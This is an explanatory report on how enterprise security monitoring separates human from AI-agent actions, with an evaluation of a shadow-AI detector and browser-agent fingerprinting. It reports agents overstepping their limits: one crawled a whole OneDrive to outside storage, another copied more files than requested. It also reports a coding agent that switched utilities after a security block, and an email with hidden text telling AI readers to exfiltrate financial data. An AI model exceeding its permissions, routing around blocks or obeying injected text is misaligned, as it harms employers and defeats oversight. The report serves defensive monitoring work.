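# Telling human from AI-agent actions in enterprise security monitoring, judging their intent, and intervening without blocking work

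## What security monitoring records and the questions it must answer

Enterprise security monitoring means recording how people and software use a company's computers, accounts and data, and searching those records for theft, misuse and attack. These records, called telemetry, cover processes, files, network connections and user input. Until recently, an entry under an employee's name usually meant that the employee had done something or that an intruder had taken over the account. Employees now also delegate routine work to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, other tools carry it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents often use the employee's own account and permissions, so an entry under the employee's name may now record something an agent did.

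Suppose 400 customer files go from a sales employee's account to an outside storage service. The log records the account name, the laptop, the time, the file names and the address of the service. At least four different events could have produced this entry. The employee may have copied the files by hand. An agent may have copied them because the employee asked it to copy all 400. An agent may have received a request to collect the files on three customers but copied the whole folder. Or an agent may have opened an email or document containing text that it wrongly treated as an instruction to send the files out, which security researchers call prompt injection.

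Agents that overreach and emails written to hijack agents both occur in practice. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* (2026) relays two stories from Rob Juncker, chief product officer of the security company Mimecast. In one, an employee built an agent to gather research data and gave it their own credentials. The agent crawled the organisation's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, and synchronised the contents to a cloud storage account. In the other, an email contained hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI tool reading it to search the inbox for financial information and intellectual property and send what it found to an outside address. Both are conference anecdotes from a vendor, without company names, so they show that such incidents happen but not how often.

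### Three questions about one log entry

An investigator looking at the 400 files has to ask who performed the action, on whose behalf, and for what purpose. The first two questions concern attribution, and the third concerns intent. For a delegated action (one that an agent carries out for a person), intent includes both what the person wanted and what task the agent was pursuing, and these can differ.

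| What happened | Who performed the copying | On whose behalf | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee copied the files by hand | The employee | The employer's, or the employee's own | Anything from a client handover to theft |
| An agent did as the employee asked | The agent | The employee's | The employee's purpose, which the wording of the task may not reveal |
| An agent exceeded its request | The agent | The employee's, for some of the files | Legitimate or not for the files in the request; nobody wanted the rest to leave |
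| An agent followed a prompt injection | The agent | The employee's on paper, an outsider's in effect | The outsider's; the employee may know nothing of it |

An investigator who establishes that an agent made the copies still has to find out who was behind it. Juncker's research agent kept running after the employee had left the company because the IT department never disabled the account, and when several people share an account, its name doesn't show which of them used it. Even if the investigator can tie the session to the employee beyond doubt, the same valid login fits all four histories. With both facts established, the copies could still be a backup that a manager requested or the first step in taking a customer list to a competitor.

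Knowing the purpose of an action also doesn't identify who was responsible. If the storage account turns out to belong to a competitor, somebody meant harm, but the employee may have had no part in it, because hidden text in an email could have supplied the destination.

The right response depends on the cause. If an employee stole the files by hand, the company needs to interview them and perhaps involve a lawyer. If an agent copied too much, the company needs to narrow its permissions and recover the extra files. If a prompt injection caused the copying, the company urgently needs to find the document containing the injected text and every other agent that has read it. Only disciplining the employee would leave that document in place.

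### What each tool would record, and what it would miss

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools detect sensitive data leaving approved places, then log the transfer, issue a warning or block it. A DLP tool would probably give the fullest account of what data left. It could match customer names or account numbers inside the files, read any confidentiality label, and record that the destination is not on the company's list of approved services. The record usually doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent started the transfer, and a rule about customer data triggers the same way for a backup as for a theft.

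Monitoring tools also have gaps in coverage. An employee can use OAuth, a consent mechanism, to give an online AI service standing permission to read the company's cloud storage. Files can then pass from one cloud to another without touching the laptop. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), an analysis of customers' alerts at the security company Intezer, describes this route as almost invisible to tools that run on the computer.

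Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the computer itself, records process, file and network activity, and responds to threats. Its most useful record for telling people from agents is the process tree, which shows which program started which. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the EDR vendor CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat (2026) that browser use by a person and by an agent looks the same in most default logs. He said an analyst can trace the process tree back to establish whether the employee launched Chrome from the desktop or an application such as Claude Cowork launched it. Zaitsev was describing his own company's product and gave no error rate. For the 400 files, EDR might well show that an agent application launched the upload. It would record little about what the files mean to the business, and nothing about a transfer between clouds.

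Even a good process tree may not show why an action was taken. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines telemetry from customers' Windows machines, including a week of blocked actions in June 2026. In one case, the code editor Cursor used a script to write a second script into the Windows startup folder, where intruders put software they want to run again after a restart. The analysts had the agent's name, the command line and a file name that hinted at an application called "EZConvert", but could not confirm what the script was for.

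In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to use a Windows utility to download a Python installer from Python's official site. When a Sophos rule blocked that, the agent switched to a different utility. The rules fired because intruders commonly use both utilities to download their own software, and switching after a block made the agent look even more like a human attacker. Sophos wants some of these rules to keep firing whether a person or an agent is acting. That seems right, because a program that dumps stored passwords creates a risk even if an agent launched it for a good reason.

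A behavioural baseline is a record of what is usual for a user, group or agent, against which software compares new activity. The idea dates back to at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described anomaly detection as declaring everything unusual for a given user or computer suspect. If the sales employee normally opens fifteen customer files a day, opening 400 stands out. Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, proposes a test of this kind in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026). He says an agent using an employee's credentials "just looks like that person being very busy" in most logs, but no employee reads 400 emails in two minutes at 3am. Juncker's research agent was detected in a similar way, by how many API calls (requests from one program to another) it made and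 how much AI processing it used.

Unusual behavior is a poor indicator of harm, though. An agent doing an approved migration departs from the employee's baseline as far as a thief does. Baselines also drift. Axelsson warned that an attacker could gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary, and an employee whose agent copies folders in bulk every week would do the same by accident. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an outside attacker working through an agent might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. A separate baseline for agents would presumably help, but VentureBeat reviewed vendors' announcements at the 2026 RSA security conference and found no vendor that shipped one.

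Insider risk management means monitoring for harm by people or agents who already have legitimate access. It groups alerts from other tools by person and adds context such as the employee's role or a recent resignation. If the sales employee gave notice last Friday, the 400 files look like theft even if the real cause was a prompt injection, and the employee would be wrongly suspected. The available figures are a reason not to presume malice even where no agent is involved. TechTarget cites a Ponemon report that attributed 53% of insider events to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users and 27% to malicious intent.

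Companies have started to count AI agents as insiders. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which 95% of companies had encountered insider risk from AI agents. Reclassifying agents does not improve the underlying record. Fishbein observes that an agent's actions set off alerts in the user's name, in many cases for things the user did not know had happened. A user's not knowing about such activity used to be decent evidence of a break-in.

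### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four measures describe how well a detector works on a given stream of activity. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The base rate is the share of all monitored actions, sessions or people that really are of the kind sought. Precision decides what an analyst's day is like, and it follows from the other three:

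$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times R}{b \times R + (1-b) \times F}$$

Here *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate.

If a company monitors 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate finds 9 of the harmful actions and flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9 out of roughly 1,009, or about 0.9%. Finding all 10 harmful actions would raise precision only to about 1.0%. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector could produce only 9 false alerts a day. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower than the original rate.

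Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection 25 years ago. He imagined a small installation producing 1,000,000 audit records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a recall of 70%, that share would fall to about 58%. He considered even 50% precision a lenient standard, because studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He conceded that nobody had run such an experiment in computer security.

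Axelsson also grouped his records, ten to an event, and the choice of unit matters when comparing published figures. An analyst can count the 400 files as 400 harmful actions or as one harmful transfer. Grouping the harmless activity the same way reduces its count by a different factor, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without its unit.

A precision figure is also hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of events that are real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that this share is far too high in research test sets, reaching 40% in one case. On a set like that, the detector in the example above would have a precision of 99.8%, compared with 0.9% in the company, even though its recall and false-positive rate would be the same.

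The base rate also depends on what the detector is looking for. TechTarget cites a report by the vendor Harmonic Security in which 22% of the files that employees uploaded to generative AI tools contained confidential information. If that figure is anywhere near right, the example detector would be correct more than 99 times in 100 when it only has to recognise confidential content. Harmful purpose is rare, so a DLP tool can be very accurate about what left the company while its alerts for theft are nearly always wrong.

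False alerts take up analysts' time. Human analysts in a user study reported in *SherAgent* (2026) needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that pace, 1,009 alerts a day would take 168 to 336 hours, or 21 to 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At twelve alerts an hour, the rate used in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux*, the work would still take ten or eleven people. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and close to 1,000 for the largest, but notes that other reports give figures well above 10,000. This single detector would produce about ten times as many alerts as the median organisation now receives in total.

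Measurements from working security teams are similar to the arithmetic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports a study by Yang and colleagues of one security operations centre, the team that receives a company's alerts, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, and attack attempts that led to no compromise for 27%. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business justification. These alerts show why judging intent is a separate problem, since the rule identified the action correctly but the action was legitimate.

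Intezer's data show a similar pattern for agents, though Intezer sells automated alert handling and sorted the alerts itself. Of roughly 16.9 million alerts, Fishbein counts about 73,000 as related to AI tools. She classes 94.1% of those as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off, and 0.02%, or about fifteen alerts, as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks was the work of a company's own agent. The precision of these alerts is 0.02% if only real attacks count as correct catches, and nearly 6% if risks such as unsafe settings also count.

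Sources define "false-positive rate" differently. Fishbein gives rates of 77% to 99% for the noisiest detections, but these are the share of alerts that were benign, which is one minus precision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the rate over the alerts that reach analysts, which excludes harmless activity that never raised an alert. The same detector can have a rate of 90% in Fishbein's sense and 0.1% in the sense used in the worked example.

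### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish actions by AI agents from actions by humans. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and published the results in March. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire; the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

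The 68% includes everyone who chose an answer below "very clearly", and so presumably some people who think they can tell agents from humans fairly well. The headline of the accompanying press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits "very", as does the report's own summary. Some respondents may also have had little to distinguish, since 18% reported no use of agents. With 228 answers, sampling error alone would be about six percentage points either way.

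More fundamentally, the survey measures opinion. It did not test whether respondents could pick out an agent's entries in a log. Security managers who have never looked closely may be more likely to answer "very clearly" than those who have.

The report's figures on accounts are probably more reliable, because they concern how a company has set up its systems. Organisations were asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, and could give several answers. 31% said that agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% under a shared or generic service account, and 36% under a dedicated identity. An agent working under a human user's identity could leave exactly the same log entry as the one for the 400 files.

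In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, which seems at odds with the 68%. A company may be able to find the person behind an action once it knows that an agent performed it, but still be unable to tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Or respondents may have agreed because the statement was flattering. Results also vary with the wording of the question. Strata Identity (2026), which commissioned another Alliance survey, reports that only 28% can trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. None of these answers comes with a recall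 or false-positive rate, which can be measured only by testing on activity of known origin.

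## Finding AI agents on Windows laptops: the Agent Detector experiment

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested Agent Detector, their open-source program that reports which AI agents are installed or running on a laptop and under whose account. A company needs that information before it can ask whether an agent copied the 400 customer files. The program mainly looks for "shadow AI", which means agents that employees use in good faith without asking the IT department. Canale and Soulis tested it on activity whose origin they already knew. On a Windows laptop, they ran scripts that imitate agents, ran ordinary developer tools for comparison, and checked which of them the program reported.

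Products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are fairly easy to find because they have an installer and a recognisable program name. But an employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python. Such a script has no installer, and Windows lists it only as python.exe. Canale and Soulis argue that it is not enough for a detector to look at what the script does, much as EDR software does to recognise unknown malware.

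### Behavioural twins

An agent typically keeps a connection open to a model service and runs commands between the model's replies. Many ordinary programs look similar. For example, the command "npm install", which developers use to fetch JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts. An administrator's script may also query an online service and then run commands on the laptop.

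Canale and Soulis state the problem formally. In their notation, the footprint that a program $p$ leaves while it runs has two parts:

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$$

Here $\beta(p)$ is the program's behaviour and $\iota(p)$ is its identity. Identity covers everything that names a specific product or service, such as a publisher's signature, an installation folder, a host name or an address range. Behaviour is everything else an observer can record, such as which processes start which, what files they touch, and the number, duration and data volume of their connections. The names of general-purpose programs such as python.exe count as behaviour because they don't identify which product is running.

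Two programs $a$ and $b$ are behavioural twins if $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ but $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$. A detector $f$ that reads only behaviour has the same input for both, so it must give the same answer:

$$\beta(a) = \beta(b) \implies f(a) = f(b)$$

If $a$ is an agent and $b$ is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alert for its twin. Canale and Soulis rightly call the statement trivial, but it matters because twins arise easily. For example, a script might contact Anthropic's model service every five seconds and pass commands to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. If the script contacts PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead, it becomes ordinary automation with the same processes and pattern of connections.

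Canale and Soulis concede that this argument applies only to programs that match in every recorded respect, and that a detector recording more data will find fewer exact matches. A model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command just after the reply ends. Both patterns count as behaviour, so a detector could use them without reading any names. Timing and volume might therefore still separate real agents from real automation, but Canale and Soulis did not test this. Their experiment covers only rules about which processes start which and whether a connection exists.

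*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and agents, and found that packet timing and volume were enough to tell different agent behaviours apart. Canale and Soulis cite an F1 score of 0.866 (a combined measure of precision and recall) for its method of identifying which agent produced a recording. *ANT* (2026) adds a dataset for testing such methods, with recordings labelled by risk, task and type of action. However, telling one agent from another is a different problem from telling an agent from a build script. The recordings also come from the network, where an observer can't tell which process on the laptop opened the connection.

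Agent Detector looks for both a connection to a model service and actions on the laptop, because a chat program may connect to the same service as an agent, but only the agent acts on the laptop.

### How Agent Detector decides

The program is designed to scan each laptop two minutes after every login and then every hour. Each scan reads information that Windows already holds and processes it roughly as follows.

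1. It lists the running processes, including which process started which, and the open network connections with the process that owns each one.
2. It works out which connections lead to a known AI service, using a catalog of 184 entries. Windows lists only a numeric address for each connection. Anthropic publishes address ranges reserved for its own service, so a match with those is strong evidence. Many other providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these, the detector reads the DNS cache, a temporary record of the names that the laptop recently looked up and the addresses it received.
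3. It ignores connections from web browsers, because other company tools already monitor web traffic.
4. For each remaining process with a connection to a model service, it checks whether that process, or one that it started, has launched a shell or another program that runs commands. If so, it reports a probable agent.
5. It looks for supporting evidence: settings that point to a model service, configuration files, installed packages and extensions, and traces of recent use. It also checks for models running on the laptop itself, which need no outside connection.
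6. It combines the evidence into one finding per tool and per user, and compares the tool with the company's approved list.

The detector gives each finding a confidence level. A connection to Anthropic's reserved addresses alone gives medium confidence that a process is using a model. A connection through a content-delivery network gives only low confidence, so the result counts only if the detector also finds a shell. Agents that edit files or control a browser without starting a shell don't satisfy the fourth step, and only other evidence can reveal them.

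None of these steps examines the purpose of an action. The company can learn from a finding that an employee is running an unapproved tool, but that tool may be doing useful work, while an approved agent may still copy too much.

Two findings on the test laptop show the difference between a commercial agent and a home-made one. Both programs connected to Anthropic and ran commands.

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made Python script |
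|---|---|---|
| Program identity | claude.exe, in a known installation folder | None; only python.exe |
| Running processes | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
| Network | Connection to Anthropic's reserved addresses | Connection to Anthropic's reserved addresses |
| Installation | Editor extension in two versions, a package and a launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
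| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |
| Result | Claude Code, active, high confidence | Probable custom agent, active, medium confidence |

After Claude Code stops running, at least traces of four of the six kinds of evidence remain. After the script stops, Windows may still have a record that Python ran, but that record alone would not identify an agent because Python runs for many reasons.

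Discovery tools that work from product lists have the same difficulty with home-made scripts. Microsoft lists the agents that its Defender security software supports, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but a script that an employee wrote last week doesn't match any type on that list. Defender's inventory has one entry for each type of agent that a person uses on a machine, so Claude Code counts once even if that person runs it in 15 project folders.

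### The test and its results

In the main part of the experiment, Canale and Soulis tested 24 programs or groups of programs, which they call episodes. Twelve were synthetic agents, three were AI components that are not agents, and nine were benign workloads. Each episode had 8 seconds to settle, and the detectors then observed it for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that period, while three simpler detectors sampled about once a second. The researchers ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's, and counted an episode as detected if a detector found it in most of the five runs.

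The twelve synthetic agents were scripts, with no language model making decisions. They contacted real services with an invalid key, were refused, and sent harmless commands to a shell on a fixed schedule. Variations included using different providers, running a local model, controlling a browser and working only intermittently. The scripts were free to run and easy to repeat, but they reproduced only the traces that the detector looks for, and eleven of the twelve kept those traces visible all the time.

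Three of the nine benign workloads were behavioural twins that ran the agents' own scripts against services without a language model. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package, copying a code repository and building a program. The last was a loop of commands in a shell that had inherited a setting meant for AI tools.

The simplest comparison detector looked only for known program names. The other two were behavioural rules. One flagged any interpreter, such as Python or PowerShell, that held a connection of the kind used for encrypted web traffic and had started a shell. The broader one applied the same test to any program. These are the results with an ordinary user's rights:

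| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as they had to, because the twins were built to satisfy exactly those rules. The rules' false alerts on ordinary software are more informative, because nobody designed that software to confuse a detector. Both rules flagged "npm install", and on the workstation itself the broader rule flagged the real Claude Code but also the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

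The precision figures depend heavily on how many twins the experiment included. Without the three twins, the interpreter rule would have one false alert instead of four, and its precision would rise from 69% to 90%. Agents also made up 12 of the 21 episodes (57%) used for these figures. A company can't expect that share among the programs it examines, so none of the three precision figures would apply there.

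Agent Detector's perfect recall needs qualifying too. It missed two of the twelve agents in two of the five runs, and with administrator rights it missed the intermittent agent every time, which reduced the score to 11 of 12. The definition of a detection was also generous. For the intermittent agent and the agent that controlled a browser, Agent Detector reported only that a process was using a model, and it reported the same for an AI component that could not act. If a detection had required both a model connection and a shell, Agent Detector would have found ten of the twelve agents, the same number as the broader behavioural rule. Its real advantage on this bench was doing so without flagging the twins.

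Canale and Soulis also compared the detector's findings on the workstation with a separate list of AI tools. The two matched on all nine entries, including one tool that the detector correctly reported as absent. This check used real products, but the script that made the list read many of the same sources as Agent Detector, so both could have missed something those sources did not record.

### Why zero false alerts in nine episodes says little

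The researchers changed two of the detector's rules after seeing results from the bench. The first version flagged the benign loop with the inherited setting because it treated any process with that setting as connected to a model. The next version required an actual connection, but it missed all four agents whose providers used content-delivery networks. The detector's reports listed missing administrator rights as the cause, and the researchers believed this until a run with those rights failed in the same way. The misses occurred because the detector was looking up DNS records in the wrong form. The researchers corrected this and ran the bench again.

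The published results therefore include five episodes that helped shape the program under test. Canale and Soulis disclose this and treat those episodes only as evidence that the corrections work. That leaves eight benign workloads, three of them twins, to test for false alerts.

Even nine clean results would leave a wide range of possible false-positive rates. If the nine workloads were a random sample of harmless activity, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0% to about 34%. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless workload in ten would have a 39% chance of passing all nine, and one that flagged one in a hundred would have a 91% chance. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the researchers would need about 370 different workloads with no false alerts, and running the same nine workloads five times doesn't increase the number of different workloads.

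The nine benign workloads were not a random sample either, and they don't represent data scientists' notebooks, large build systems or administrators' automation across a company. The detector may raise false alerts when an unrelated website shares a content-delivery address with a model provider. If an employee's laptop has recently looked up the provider's name, a harmless program connected to the other website may appear to be using a model. The detector also treats the launch of Git, Python or Node.js as a sign of an agent's action, and developers' scripts start these programs constantly. None of the benign workloads triggered this error, but few of them used the same content-delivery networks as model providers.

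Even a low rate of false notices matters because the scans are frequent. A company with 2,000 laptops, each scanned eight times in a working day, would run 16,000 scans a day. If one scan in a thousand produced a false notice, there would be 16 needless interruptions a day across the company. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent trial with real employees to measure the actual rate, but they have not run one.

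### What an hourly scan misses

The timing of the bench scans also favoured Agent Detector, because each took place soon after an agent started, when the DNS cache usually still held the provider's name. For the providers in the experiment, DNS records typically expire within one to five minutes, and an agent that keeps one connection open doesn't need to look up the name again. After the record expires, the detector can still find the connection but can no longer identify it as leading to a model service, unless the provider has reserved addresses.

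To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis kept twelve agent connections open for six minutes, three for each of four providers. The detector identified none of them after 295 seconds, although all twelve were still open. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Software that recorded DNS lookups as they happened would avoid this problem, but it would have to run all the time and store more information about employees' activity.

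Short-lived agents cause a similar difficulty because a script that finishes in five seconds will almost certainly be gone by the next scan. Commercial products leave installation files and history, but a home-made script may leave only the record that Python ran.

Some agents also run where the detector can't scan. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own processes and connections, which the scan of the main Windows system doesn't include. All the detectors missed an agent running in WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows. Agents in a provider's cloud have no process on the laptop. Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediate service that wasn't in the catalog.

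Repeated scans improve the chance of finding an agent that works intermittently. In a separate trial, Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector reported it in 15 scans, a rate of about 0.38. If five hourly scans each have that chance, the scans are independent, and the agent works throughout, the chance of at least one detection is:

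$$1 - (1 - 0.38)^5 \approx 0.91$$

The unrounded rate, 15/40, gives a five-scan figure of 90.5%. With only 40 scans, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.54, which puts the five-scan figure between about 73% and 98%.

Both assumptions are doubtful for a real agent. An agent that runs a ten-minute job at half past every hour will never be running during a scan on the hour. On the bench, detection of the intermittent agent depended on whether the third scan happened just before or just after the agent closed its connection. If the agent works during only one of the five scans, the chance falls back to 38%.

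Detection also depends on the agent's provider. Every detection in this trial relied on Anthropic's reserved addresses. For a provider without reserved addresses, the detector would need to catch the agent's connection and shell together, which it did in only four of the 40 scans. At that rate, five independent scans would find the agent about 41% of the time.

### Finding an agent does not explain a file copy

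Suppose Agent Detector reports at 14:00 that Claude Code is active on the sales employee's laptop, and the 400 customer files leave at 14:20. The agent may have copied the files, but the employee could also have copied them by hand while Claude Code was waiting for its next instruction. The report doesn't show which happened, because Agent Detector doesn't record which files a process opens or sends. A report that finds no agent doesn't rule one out either, because the scans can miss many agents.

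"Active" does not mean that somebody was using the application at the time. When run with administrator rights, the detector found two background services belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex application. Windows runs these services whether or not anybody is using the applications.

The process tree can link a particular command to a particular agent, which a report that the agent is running cannot do. Sophos used it to connect blocked actions to agents on customers' machines. In one example, Claude Code started a shell, which led through a browser automation tool and Node.js to a PowerShell command that decrypted browser data. Sophos still had to judge the purpose from context, and thought the command was almost certainly benign.

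A tool that looks only at running processes can miss this kind of link. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their experiment, and in an early run Agent Detector attributed one of the test programs to it. The attribution was correct, because the coding agent had started the program, but it interfered with the test. The researchers then started each program through a small launcher that exited afterwards, so the scan could no longer trace the program back to the coding agent. Software that records every process as it starts could preserve the connection.

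*Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a more complete way to record agent activity. Its system works in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls processes and files. The system marks an agent's process, and the mark passes to any process that a marked process starts and any file it writes to. An investigator could then see that a file came from an agent's chain of processes even if those processes had ended.

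But *Agent-Warden* also marks an ordinary process that reads a marked file. If an employee opened an agent's report in a text editor and saved some notes, the notes would carry the agent's mark even though a person had written them. For the 400 files, such a mark could show that an agent had influenced the activity, but an investigator would still need to examine the individual steps to find out who copied them. Mouse and typing activity, or the agent's own session record, could provide further evidence, but Agent Detector doesn't read either of them.

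Microsoft acknowledges the same gap in its announcement of agent monitoring for Defender. It says that local agents run as ordinary processes and that security teams have little information for investigating what an agent did. With an inventory of agents, those teams know where to look for that information.

### The notice and the decision not to block

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, it opens a window on the employee's screen. Recent use or installation is enough to trigger this, even if the agent isn't running. The notice lists the tools and marks each as approved or not approved. It explains that agents can read files, run commands and send data to outside services, and links to the company's AI policy. The window has no close button, and the employee must tick a box confirming they have read and understood the policy before pressing "I accept".

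The computer then records the user, the tools and the version of the text in the Windows event log. Accepting the notice doesn't approve the agent. The window returns at every scan that finds the tool, so an employee with an unapproved agent installed could see it about eight times in a working day.

Canale and Soulis chose a notice over blocking partly because they expect blocked employees to move to personal devices or websites, where the company would know even less about their use of AI. They also think most of these employees mean no harm and may not know the policy or which tools the company has approved. Companies that want to block an agent already have software that can block programs or connections to a service. The researchers contrast their notice with Microsoft's discovery tool, which, according to its deployment guidance, doesn't notify employees of its scans.

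These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment did not measure how the notice affects people. No employees took part, and the laptop was not enrolled in a company's management system. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of how many people would read the notice, remove an unapproved agent, ask for permission or simply click "I accept". The researchers also did not compare the notice with blocking. They cite a mathematical model of AI governance to support their claim that prohibition achieves little, but the model can't show how employees would react. Someone tired of seeing the notice every hour might also move their work to a personal laptop.

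The computing load of scanning is better established, at least on this machine. A scan took a median of 154 milliseconds and used less than half a second of processor time. The interruption to employees is likely to matter far more. Canale and Soulis recognise that people may tire of the notice, and leave it to field studies to determine how often it should appear. They are also inconsistent about who would see it. When describing the design, they say that an employee with only approved tools never receives the notice, but when discussing its drawbacks, they say that such an employee sees it at every scan.

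A record of acceptance is limited evidence, because any program running under the employee's account, including an agent, could write the same entry in the event log. The entry doesn't prove that the employee read the notice, or even that a person pressed the button.

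## Telling people from agents inside a web browser

Agent Detector ignores network connections from web browsers, so it would largely miss an agent that works inside one. Such agents are now ordinary products. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, while OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in agent. The sales employee could ask any of them to open the company's customer database and download the 400 files.

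Actions in a browser are hard to attribute because the agent can use almost everything that normally identifies the employee. Websites recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) that Claude for Chrome can inherit cookies from the user's browser, and that agents running on a laptop use the laptop's own network address. The database would therefore record the same account, device and address whether the employee or the agent clicked "download". The process tree also helps little, because the employee launched Chrome and the agent runs inside it.

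Agents that run in the provider's cloud are easier to notice. ChatGPT Agent always reached the test sites of Fayolle and colleagues through the same hosting company, from which a sales employee would not normally log in. Other cloud agents came through more than 30 different networks, so the address is not a reliable way to identify even cloud agents.

### How typing and scrolling become a label

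The remaining evidence comes from the page itself. A website can run a script in the visitor's browser to collect a browser fingerprint, a behavioural fingerprint or both. A browser fingerprint describes the software and the machine, such as the screen resolution, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint describes how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

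For typing, the browser reports one event when a key goes down and another when it comes up. If key $i$ goes down at time $d_i$ and comes up at time $u_i$, the script can calculate how long the visitor held the key and how long they waited before pressing the next one:

$$\text{hold}_i = u_i - d_i \qquad \text{gap}_i = d_{i+1} - u_i$$

If someone presses A at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 95 and presses I at 215, the hold time is 95 milliseconds and the gap between keys is 120. Software calculates the average, median and spread of these hold times and gaps over the whole session. It also summarizes the length and duration of each scroll and the direction and curvature of the pointer's path, so each session becomes one row of numbers.

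A classifier learns from sessions whose origin the researchers know. Many classifiers use decision trees, which sort sessions with a series of simple tests. A tree might check whether the median gap is below 20 milliseconds, then whether the pointer ever moved along a curve. XGBoost, a widely used program, builds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It adds up the trees' scores for each possible label and picks the label with the highest total. The classifier can choose only among labels it has learned, so it labels an unfamiliar agent as whatever that agent most resembles, which could be "human".

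### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) tested this approach on five commercial browsing agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern). The researchers built a website where visitors booked a flight by filling in a long form, searched a shop for keyboards and put three in the cart, or read a forum thread and posted a summary of it. Each visitor received a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

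Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the tasks. 56 undergraduates also did each task three times on their own computers. The paper reports 546 student sessions, although nine from each student would make 504. The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each session. They then trained XGBoost to identify the agent or label the visitor as human, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

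The differences in typing were enormous. These are the averages in milliseconds:

| Visitor | How text entered the field | Gap between keys | Time holding a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only for the last 20 characters of longer texts | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion; typing when the prompt required it | 0.6 | 0.9 |
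| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with a keyboard shortcut | None | 66.6 |
| Comet | Pasting; on Windows, after a shortcut that selects the old text | None | 3.0 |
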